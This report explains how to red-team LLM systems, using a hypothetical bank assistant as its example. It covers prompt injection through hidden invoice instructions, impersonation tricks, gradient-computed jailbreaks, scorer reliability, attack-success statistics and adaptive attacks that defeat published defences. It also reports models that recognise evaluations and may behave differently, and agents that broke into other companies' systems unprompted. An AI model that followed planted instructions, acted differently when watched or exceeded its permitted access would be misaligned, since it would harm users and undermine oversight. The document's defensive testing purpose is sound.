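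Microsoft's *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool) lets testers assemble testing campaigns from separate parts. Its documentation describes datasets of prompts, attacks that manage the steps, converters that change a prompt's form, targets that receive it, and scorers that report what happened. A memory stores the conversation so the attack can continue from the previous reply.

For the bank, a tester could set the goal of obtaining the neighbour's balance and choose an attack that escalates gradually. One converter could translate each message into Polish, and another could turn it into a Word document. After every reply, the scorer would check for the balance, and the attack would either stop or continue with another message. If the bank later changed its model, the tester could replace the target and keep the rest. Microsoft also offers ready-made scenarios, a command-line scanner and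 a graphical interface for people who want to attack by hand.

Attacks that adapt to the target can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers beat recent defences more than 90% of the time, although those defences had reported attack success rates near zero in fixed tests. This matters to the bank because a supplier could quote the near-zero figure in good faith.

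The review is weaker evidence than the term "systematic" suggests. Srivastava and colleagues searched five databases for open-access computer science papers in English from 2022 to 2025, and excluded the preprint server arXiv because its papers are not peer-reviewed. The search accepted papers that matched any one of a long list of terms, including "automated" and "profanity", and returned work on recognising handwritten digits. The evidence on adaptive attacks comes from individual studies that the review cites, some of them preprints, and not from combining results across the papers it found.

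A steered conversation also depends on the judge's feedback. If the judge scores a polite refusal as progress, the attacker may use its remaining messages on an approach that doesn't work. promptfoo normally stops an iterative attack when it finds a vulnerability or reaches the maximum number of attempts. This is an efficient way to show that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how many other ways there are to reach the same data.

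### Agents and planted instructions

To test for indirect prompt injection, the tester has to place an instruction where the assistant will find it and then give the assistant an innocent task. PyRIT can treat the place where the instruction is stored and the assistant as separate targets. In Microsoft's example, an attack writes to a storage account, and a later target reads from it. At the bank, the tester would upload an invoice containing a hidden instruction and then pose as the customer and ask for a summary.

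The tester needs to run the same task with a clean invoice and with one that contains a hidden instruction. If the assistant fails to open either file, its failure to obey the instruction doesn't show that it resisted the attack. When it does read the invoice with the hidden instruction, the scorer should check what the assistant did, such as whether it created a link containing the customer's payments.

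Simulated tools let the tester watch an agent attempt harmful actions without allowing any harm. A fake mail service can accept and save the agent's message without sending it, and a fake account tool can record a forbidden request. promptfoo includes tests that poison an agent's memory or the documents it searches. For coding agents, it can place marked files outside the folder where the agent is allowed to work, so any sign of their contents shows that the agent crossed the boundary.

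These simulations can overstate or understate the risk. An imitation account tool that grants every request may show that the model will break the rules, even though the bank's real tool would have blocked the request. But the real tool might return payment references written by customers, which could contain instructions that the imitation records lack. The bank therefore needs to run at least some tests on the real software, using invented accounts.

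Tests can also miss attacks that span more than one session. Srivastava and colleagues describe instructions that remain in an agent's memory and take effect in a later session. A tester who clears the memory after every attempt will not find them. The researchers therefore recommend judging an agent's whole sequence of actions across a task, including its use of memory and tools.

### Attacks computed from the weights

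A tester who has a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the chance of a forbidden reply. One method, greedy coordinate gradient, adds a string of text to a request and uses these calculations to find promising replacements for parts of the string. It tries a selection of them, keeps the one that works best and repeats. The final string often looks like nonsense. AutoDAN, a related method, evolves existing jailbreaks into new ones that read more naturally.

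Such tests can find weaknesses that a person would be unlikely to guess. The bank's supplier can run them, but the bank cannot, because it can access the model only through an interface. Promptfoo adds that the methods tend to be slow and tailored to the model being attacked.

However, some of the resulting attacks also work on other models. Derczynski and colleagues considered them transferable enough to include in garak, which can run the calculation on a model whose weights are available. The bank could try those strings on its own assistant. Any that worked would be a real finding, but even if they all failed, a string computed for the bank's own model might still work, so the result would be weak evidence of safety. These attacks also mainly target what the model says, so the bank would learn little about its account tool.

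### Deciding whether an attack worked

All these methods need a scorer, and the right one depends on the question.

| Scorer | Cost | Suitable question | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Almost nothing per reply, after someone writes the rule | Did the assistant call the account tool with another customer's number? | Misses a breach in an unexpected form, or flags a harmless use of a forbidden word |
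| Trained classifier | Low per reply, but needs labelled examples | Is this reply abusive? | Errs on languages, styles or models unlike its training examples |
| Language model | A paid call or computing time for each reply | Did this reply break the bank's policy on advice? | Reacts to style, misreads the policy or accepts a false statement that an action took place |
| Person | Highest, and slowest | How serious is this unusual failure? | Tires, overlooks details or disagrees with other reviewers |

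One of garak's detectors for role-play attacks searches the model's replies for phrases such as "Developer Mode". A refusal that repeats the phrase could trigger a false alarm, and a model that complied without using it would go undetected. A rule works better when it checks the reply against an outside source. To catch invented software packages, for example, garak checks whether each recommended package exists in a public repository.

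A rule that looks for the wording of a refusal can also miss a leak. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a model replied that it could not permit the request, then listed the secret data anyway. A rule that searched for the secret itself, like the search for the neighbour's unusual balance, would have caught this.

Language models used as judges can take context into account, but attackers and the style of a reply can influence them. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which changing the style of replies raised a judge's miss rate for harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. In the most extreme case, deliberate manipulation led a judge to classify every harmful reply as safe. The bank should test its scorer on replies that people have labelled, including some in the style of its own assistant.

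garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes such a check. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the scorer flags. garak ranks its detectors by a combination of the two, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Two scorers with the same combined score can differ in ways that matter to the user. Suppose a set of replies contains 100 real failures. A scorer with 90% precision and 60% recall finds 60 of them and raises about seven false alarms. A scorer with 60% precision and 90% recall finds 90 but raises 60 false alarms. Both have an F1 score of 0.72. The first would probably suit the bank's engineers, while the second would probably suit its security team.

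The bank can combine scorers. Rules can check every tool call and search every reply for known secrets, a language model can judge the replies that depend on policy, and people can read everything flagged. People also need to read a sample of the results marked as passes, because NVISO's reviewer would have found the missed failure there. Scorer mistakes also affect any success rate calculated from the results.

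### Automated and manual attacks compared

Mulla and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode made the largest comparison of manual and automated attacks. They analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, the company's public training site, between February 2024 and March 2025. The site offered 30 challenges in which users tried to make a language model reveal a hidden string or break some other restriction. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send their attacks. The site verified each solution, so the study largely avoided the scoring problems of ordinary red teaming.

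The widely repeated success rates of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones are calculated per user per challenge, however many attempts the user made. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Automation played some part in 347 of the user-challenge pairs, about 5% of the total.

| Approach to a challenge | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
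| Automation only | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work together | 63.1% |

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. That difference alone could produce a large gap in success rates. If every attempt had the average 1.97% chance of success and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, while 472 would almost always succeed. This calculation does not predict the study's results, because real attempts vary in quality and challenges vary in difficulty, but it shows why the comparison can't separate the effect of the quality of automated attempts from the effect of their number.

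The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to the problem. They labelled sessions as automated if they had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if they had ten or fewer. A trained classifier and two language models helped sort the less obvious cases. The number of attempts therefore affected both how a session was labelled and how likely it was to succeed. They acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

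Users also chose their own methods. People who write programs to attack models may be more skilled or more determined than casual visitors, and 41.1% of all users never solved a challenge. Difficulty could also distort the comparison, since people have little reason to automate a task they can finish by hand in a few minutes. On the challenge that attracted the most users, 33% of those who worked manually solved it, compared with 27% of those who used automation. A fair test would randomly assign similar testers to each method and give them the same time or budget.

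In the study, one automated attack failed 613 times before a misspelt table name led a model to reveal private data. In another challenge, a person obtained the secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones, although easy challenges probably account for part of the difference.

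Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategies and programs explore the variations. The advice is sensible, but their success rates do not establish it, because users who combined manual work with automation solved fewer challenges than those who only automated. Some of them may have automated after failing a hard challenge by hand, and the study cannot show how they would have done with either method alone.

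## What does an attack success rate tell you?

In one round of tests on the bank's assistant, testers pursue 100 goals, such as obtaining a neighbour's balance, and make 50 attempts at each. The scorer counts 100 of the 5,000 attempts as successes, so the attack success rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per goal, meaning the share of goals the testers reached at least once, depends on how the successes are spread across the goals. It is 64% if the successes cover 64 different goals, but 10% if they all come from the same ten.

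The two rates can differ greatly, as they did in the data Mulla and colleagues analysed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a Microsoft critique of published jailbreak research, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but the figure is usually a share of goals. They also found that many papers define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

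### How persistence changes the rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

| Attempts at 2% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

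The bank can partly control which row applies. If it locks customers out of the chat after five suspicious requests, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of succeeding, but an attacker with 40 stolen accounts is back to 98%.

Real attempts are not independent, and goals may not be equally hard, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. Suppose ten of the 100 goals have a 20% chance of success per attempt and the other 90 have none. The average is still 2%, but 50 attempts at each goal will almost certainly reach those ten and no others, so the rate per goal stays at 10%. Attempts that reuse one template also tend to fail together. A skilled attacker, by contrast, learns from each refusal, so later attempts are more likely to work.

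Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the spread of difficulty among requests matters. They put 100 harmful requests to two older Llama 2 models and collected 49 replies to each request at each of 49 settings. The settings differed partly in temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, so measuring only that rate would have missed most of the effect of temperature. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with temperature, because many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working.

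### Being right every time

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the assistant has to protect the neighbour's balance every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this kind of consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four, with one question and three close variants. The researchers collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be right. A model that answers correctly five times out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 33% on this measure, because five of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer. The strictest score requires 16 correct answers across a whole family.

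The five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster in particular families of questions.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that two models can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks on each run. Engineers can repair or block failures that cluster on the same tasks, but failures that change from run to run are much harder to plan for.

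Kelly and colleagues tested models on questions that at least one model had got wrong, not on attacks. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so the size of the gap would not apply to a bank's text assistant. The bank could still use the method by sending each forbidden request four times in each of four wordings, and passing the assistant on that request only if it withholds the data all 16 times.

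### What a clean result proves

Now suppose that 300 attacks all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 failed attacks in a row, and a bound of 0.01% about 30,000. At a rate just under 1%, 10,000 attacks in a year would produce nearly 100 breaches.

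Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that critics go too far when they dismiss clean results altogether. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security vendor, asks how far a result should shift the odds between two possible harm rates, one half the size of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts with no failures shift the odds about fourteenfold towards the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. When the higher rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure in 520 prompts is stronger evidence for the higher rate than no failures would be for the lower one.

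These calculations cover only inputs like the ones in the test. If all 300 attacks were role-play in English, the bank learns nothing about hidden text in an invoice. The attempts must also be roughly independent. If the testers had run 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always worked or never did, they would have only 30 independent trials. Up to about 10% of similar prompts could then still work.

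*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, treats this problem more formally. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that the test might have included. The report analyses 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, using a generalized linear mixed model. This statistical method estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each language model is, whereas a simple average treats every question alike.

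Estimates of generalized accuracy had wider margins of error, because a different selection of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed models gave narrower margins than simpler methods but required more assumptions about the data. They also separated variation in a model's answers to the same question from variation in its performance across questions. Models averaged roughly 83% both on a set of word problems about tables and on a set about logical fallacies. On the table problems, their answers to any single question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from one question to the next.

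A bank could analyse its attack results in the same way to learn whether a few prompts cause most of the failures. But "similar questions" is a weak guide to what attackers will do, because they look for inputs unlike those the bank has tested.

### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

So far the scorer has been perfect. A real scorer catches only some of the successful attacks, a share called its sensitivity (the same quantity as recall). It also flags some failed attacks as successes, and the share of failed attacks it flags is its false-positive rate. The rate it reports mixes the two:

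observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a scorer with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate marks 8% of attacks as successful, the true success rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. In 1,000 attempts, about 35 attacks worked and the scorer flagged 32 of them. It also flagged 48 of the 965 that failed, so most of its 80 flags were false alarms.

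The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the bank estimated the 5% false-positive rate by having people label 200 failed attacks, of which the scorer had wrongly flagged ten as successes. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%, and the corrected success rate anywhere from about 6% down to zero. The bank would improve the estimate more by labelling extra replies than by running extra attacks.

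False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors, an assistant that never fails would still be flagged at least once on 92% of goals after 50 attempts at each. A rate per goal therefore means little until a person has confirmed the flags.

### Scorers in adversarial tests

Developers usually check a language-model scorer against human labels on ordinary replies, but attacks produce unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used scorers with 6,642 human labels for replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the scorers did only slightly better than guessing.

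Best-of-N is an attack that tries up to 10,000 small variations of a request and keeps the reply most likely to count as harmful. Against one model, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. Checking whether scorers agree would not catch every error, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

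The "coin flip" in the title applies only to difficult cases. People labelled only replies that another classifier had flagged as harmful. This excluded the easy refusals, so the scorers would look better on a full set of replies. It also excluded harmful replies that the classifier had missed.

Other research has found large errors of that kind. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language models the same 900 replies and scoring instructions. The share they counted as compliance with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models, of a type researchers often run on their own computers to save money, accounted for most of the spread. They tended to label a harmful answer as evasive if it was presented as fiction or history. On a second set of 900 replies, one of the three labelled none as compliance, although it agreed with the reference scorer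 on 78% of them. Most of the replies were plain refusals, so it could miss every successful attack and still agree with the reference scorer most of the time.

Bin Safi did not establish which labels were correct. Human annotators who read small samples from the two sets put compliance at 27% and 28%. The reference scorer put it at 17% and 15% for the same replies, which suggests that even the better scorers undercounted. *ADVERSA* (2026) offers another possible reason for undercounting: a model trained to refuse harmful requests may also be less likely to score a reply as a full success.

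The bank can't assume its scorer errs in a particular direction, which is one more reason for people to read the replies it passed as well as those it flagged. Bin Safi also recommends printing how many replies the scorer put in each category, which takes almost no effort. A scorer that found 180 evasive replies and no compliant ones needs a closer look.

### Why two published rates are seldom comparable

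A bank choosing between two suppliers may read that attacks succeeded 3% of the time against one model and 12% against the other. Chouldechova and colleagues say such rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. They liken comparing rates that estimate different quantities to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

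A well-known study reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for greedy coordinate gradient, a method that computes attack strings from a model's weights. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the new attack had 392 replies to choose from for each request and the older one had only one. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

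The attack set can also make the rate misleading. In another study, models complied with 31% to 52% of requests that were labelled harmful and contained no jailbreak. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity and judged that only one clearly did.

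Using the same scorer for two systems does not guarantee a fair comparison. In one worked example, attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

| What changed | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per request (plain requests to Llama 2 7B) | 31% with one reply | 83% with 50 replies |
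| Scorer (same 900 replies) | 1.0% complied | 24.8% complied |
| Scoring decisions (same 900 replies) | 42.3% not refused | 58.7% not refused |
| Source of the requests (same model and scorer) | 42.8% not refused | 58.1% not refused |

The first row, from Chouldechova and colleagues, somewhat overstates the effect of repetition because the two figures also came from different scorers and the higher one was measured at a high temperature. The other rows come from Bin Safi. In the third, the biggest single change came from deciding how to label a reply that explains how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Part of the gap in the last row comes from a different mix of harms, and after adjusting for that, Bin Safi could not rule out that the gap was zero.

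Kaur adds that even an accurate rate may not distinguish good systems from bad ones. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, the bank can't use that rate to tell which kind it has bought. The bank could solve most of these problems by testing both suppliers' models itself, with the same goals, number of attempts and scoring rules, and by measuring the scorer's errors separately for each model.

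### What NIST asks evaluators to document

NIST released draft voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), on January 30, 2026. NFHA and its partners commented on this draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

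NIST asks evaluators to record what they want to measure and how they will use the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that they should also state what each benchmark measures and whether it measures its target directly or through a proxy. They should give margins of error and avoid claims that go beyond the test. According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft also has evaluators document settings such as the number of trials per question, consider publishing results for individual questions alongside averages, and, as an emerging practice, release transcripts. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement.

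Following these practices, the bank would replace "2% attack success rate" with something like "100 successes in 5,000 attempts, spread over 23 of 100 goals, with 50 attempts per goal against the June version". It would also give the margin of error and describe the goals. Bin Safi's proposed minimum for jailbreak studies would also require the bank to report the exact scorer, its full instructions and its count for each category.

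As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, still linked to the initial draft in its guidance, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* excludes red teaming and NIST's draft concentrates on capabilities, so neither document gives a bank guidance on how to choose attacks or set an attempt budget.

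### Models that recognise a test

These statistics apply to real use only if a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies in the study scored higher than its predecessors.

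The study shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they notice unprompted or act differently when they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in six models, internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones, even when the models weren't asked to tell them apart. Some models also mention that a prompt looks like a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

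Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues report that several teams suppressed or strengthened the internal signals linked to test recognition and found that safety-related behaviour changed as a result. This is stronger evidence than a model's remarks, because the researchers changed the signals and observed the effect. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

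An attack success rate could rise or fall if the model recognizes that it is being tested. The model might refuse more often because it is being checked, or break rules more freely because nothing real is at stake. Unless the bank knows which way the rate moved, it cannot correct for this effect as it can for scorer error.

Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by giving the bank's test copy plausible customer names and ordinary payment histories, and by placing the attacks in the middle of normal conversations. The software that Li and colleagues released can estimate how recognisable a test is. Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

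Developers can also alter a model's internal activity during a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. The bank cannot do this through its supplier's interface, but it can ask whether the supplier has run its safety tests with test recognition suppressed, and how much the results changed.

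## How do security teams use tests before release?

Before release, a security team uses tests to decide what must change and whether the system can go live. Suppose the bank wants its assistant on the website in eight weeks. Before then, its security team has to choose which attackers to imitate, find failures, confirm and rank them, get them repaired, and attack the system again to test the repairs. Someone with the authority to stop the launch then has to review the remaining failures.

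### Planning the exercise

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, divides red teaming into four steps: plan the exercise, run the attacks, analyse the results and act on them. The paper focuses on harmful content on online services and is not formal guidance, but a bank can follow the same steps. Planning starts with choosing a team, which might combine software testers, subject specialists and engineers who can automate attacks. The team then decides whether to look for anything unexpected or concentrate on particular harms. Ofcom advises firms to define those harms clearly, decide in advance how to measure the results and keep the option of cancelling the launch.

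The bank can choose the harms by starting from the damage an attack could do and working back to the ways of causing it, as Microsoft's Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The bank's assistant can look up payments but can't make them, so the team rules out theft by transfer and concentrates on leaked account data. Its threat model includes a customer who is curious about a neighbour, a criminal with a stolen login, and a stranger who gets a customer to upload a document. It also covers customers who mean no harm, because Ofcom's scenarios include ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse and attempts to get past filters.

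The next step is to set the scope and the rules of engagement, which define what the testers may attack, when, and with which accounts. The bank limits the team to the test copy and its invented customers, and puts the supplier's servers and all outside websites off limits. Testers must stop and report if they find real data, and a named person can halt the exercise at any hour. The bank also gets its supplier's written consent, because a burst of jailbreak attempts could otherwise get the bank's account suspended.

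Firms rarely publish what these tests cost, but Ofcom has collected some evidence. OpenAI invited 50 experts to attack GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, or $50,000 to $200,000 in fees alone. Google's exercises typically last six weeks to three months.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues published lessons from this work in January 2025. Their paper is based on the team's experience, and Microsoft chose which cases to include, so it is a better guide to where to look for vulnerabilities than to how often systems fail.

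The red team describes each attack in terms of the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. In one case, a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activity but often complied when similar requests appeared as text in an image. In another, an outdated video-processing component could have let an attacker reach internal resources.

The team also connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish. Two further cases involved no attacker. In one, testers posed as distressed users of a chatbot. In the other, they asked an image generator for scenes with bosses and secretaries, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the gender of each figure by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an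 attacker extracts it on purpose.

The most useful lesson for the bank from Microsoft's tests is that simple attacks often work as well as attacks computed from a model's weights, especially when testers combine several weaknesses across a system. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. They then planted an instruction to generate code that ran those functions and extracted private user data. The bank's team should therefore begin with simple attacks on the whole assistant, including its ordinary software. Microsoft used automation to test more widely but relied on specialists to judge replies on subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity.

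Microsoft was already testing assistants with tools in 2024, but far more systems now act as agents for their users, and an attack on an agent can succeed without leaving a trace in the conversation. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a contest in which attackers tried to hijack agents through hidden instructions without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model. The contest is weak evidence of how often a bank's customers will meet such an attack, but the secrecy condition matters because a customer who receives an accurate summary of an invoice has no reason to complain, even if the assistant has also sent the payment history to a stranger.

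Microsoft's scheme also treats the actor as a person. In 2026, models under test broke into other companies' systems although nobody had told them to attack those companies, so a threat model for a capable agent now has to include the agent itself as a possible actor.

### From a suspicious reply to a severity rating

After three weeks, the bank's team has dozens of suspicious results. It repeats each attack in new conversations and checks the tool logs, and most of the results turn out to be scorer errors or balances that the model invented. Three findings remain:

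- When a customer claims to be a branch manager, the assistant fetches a neighbour's balance in 6 of 200 attempts.
- When an uploaded invoice contains a hidden instruction, the assistant puts the customer's payments into a web link in 9 of 100 attempts.
- When customers ask ordinary questions about savings, the assistant recommends a particular account in 12 of 300 conversations, which the bank's policy forbids.

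Engineers use severity ratings to decide what to repair first. Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker gets in and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The first part includes whether the attack works over the internet and whether it requires a login.

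Under version 3.1 of CVSS, the branch-manager trick scores 6.5, or "medium", if the team rates the attack's complexity as low, and 5.3 if the team rates it as high because success depends partly on luck. Those are the only two complexity ratings, so a trick that works once in 50 attempts can get the same score as one that works once in 5,000. Version 4.0 has a separate rating for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, including some that may take several tries, but that rating also has only two values.

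Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why harmful replies are harder to rate than ordinary software flaws. Testers may not know how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to cause the failure again. They seldom know why the prompt worked, so they can't predict which others would. They also need a detailed policy to decide how harmful the reply was. CVSS has no obvious way to score the savings advice, because the assistant leaked nothing, altered nothing and stayed online.

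How much a low success rate should reduce the severity depends on who triggers the failure. The branch-manager trick works 3% of the time, but a persistent criminal can keep trying, so the low rate protects the neighbour only if the bank also limits the number of attempts. Customers who ask about savings aren't trying to cause a failure, so the team can estimate the number of failures from the rate. At 4%, 10,000 such conversations a month would produce about 400 forbidden recommendations.

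OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its security guidance, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Early drafts start from a CVSS score and adjust it for features of an agent such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour. These features help show how far damage could spread, but security teams still have to measure how often a particular attack works.

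Other schemes grade the model's replies. Ofcom describes a five-point scale from the safety company ActiveFence that separates a refusal from a reply showing that the model did not understand the request. Both replies are harmless today, but a more capable model might understand the dangerous request and answer it, a risk that a count of safe and unsafe replies would not show.

Until a standard exists, the bank is better off recording the damage, the success rate and the number of attempts an attacker can make as separate entries. A single number would not distinguish a rare but disastrous failure from a frequent minor one, and the two need different repairs.

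### Repair

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. The bank separates these roles too, which keeps testers from assessing their own work but can leave findings waiting for another team to act. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it difficult to add safeguards after an exercise, and that some skip this step to launch sooner.

When a test finds a failure, firms can retrain the model, change the filters or widen later tests. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a failure that took a long exchange to produce, such as more than 20 messages, because ordinary users don't behave that way. This is a reasonable way to rank accidental harms, but a poor reason to ignore a leak of account data, since a thief has a strong incentive to keep trying.

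The bank can't retrain its supplier's model, and it shouldn't rely on the model to prevent the worst failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it can reveal any private information in that input. The bank's engineers therefore change the account tool so that it returns data only for the logged-in customer, whatever account number the model sends. For the invoices, they add software that removes links to unfamiliar websites. For the savings advice, they can change only the system prompt, so they rewrite it.

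### Retesting against attackers who adapt

After a repair, the team can retest by running the old attacks again. If an attack used to work 3% of the time, the team needs about 100 attempts without a success to be fairly confident that the repair reduced that rate. But even 1,000 failed attempts would show only that the repair stops attacks the engineers knew about when they designed it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how misleading such results can be. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it, then repeatedly revised the input based on the results. Depending on the defence, a program calculated the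 revisions from the model's weights, a language model learned from its earlier attempts, or a search program varied the most promising prompts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, in case some had only fooled the scorer.

| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
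| Extra instructions | Remind the model which text to trust | Above 95% against two defences, where fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time |
| Training on known attacks | Teach the model to resist similar ones | 96% against a defence that had reported 2% |
| Filters | Have another model detect attacks | Above 90% against three filters and 71% against a fourth |
| Hidden checks | Run a test that the attacker does not know about | 76% against one defence, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked |

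On a selected set of cases, the contestants together beat every defence, while the search program succeeded in 69% of the cases. This result compares many people with one program, but it is a good reason to keep people in the retest.

These percentages do not predict what would happen to the bank. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, and those attacking filters could see each filter's confidence score, which no customer would see. They wanted to learn whether anyone could break a defence, regardless of the resources needed. They also tested different defences in different ways, so the results cannot be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, though they found that combining several did not solve the problem.

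The bank should therefore never approve a launch solely because few attacks on a fixed list succeed. It should give capable people a full description of each repair and a set time to defeat it, and ask its supplier whether anyone has tested the model in the same way. It should also favour repairs that limit the damage when the model is fooled.

In the bank's retest, the testers still get the model to request the neighbour's balance, but the account tool rejects the request every time. The link filter stops all the old invoice attacks. Testers who know how the filter works need two days to get payment data out by another route, and their new attack succeeds in 2 of 300 attempts. The rewritten system prompt reduces the number of conversations containing forbidden savings advice from 12 in 300 to 3 in 300.

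### Who signs, and what happens to the remaining risk

Before the exercise began, the bank set a release gate that barred launch while anyone could obtain another customer's data through the assistant. The assistant fails that test because of the invoice attack. Fixing the rule in advance helps because two successes in 300 attempts would be easy to dismiss a week before launch.

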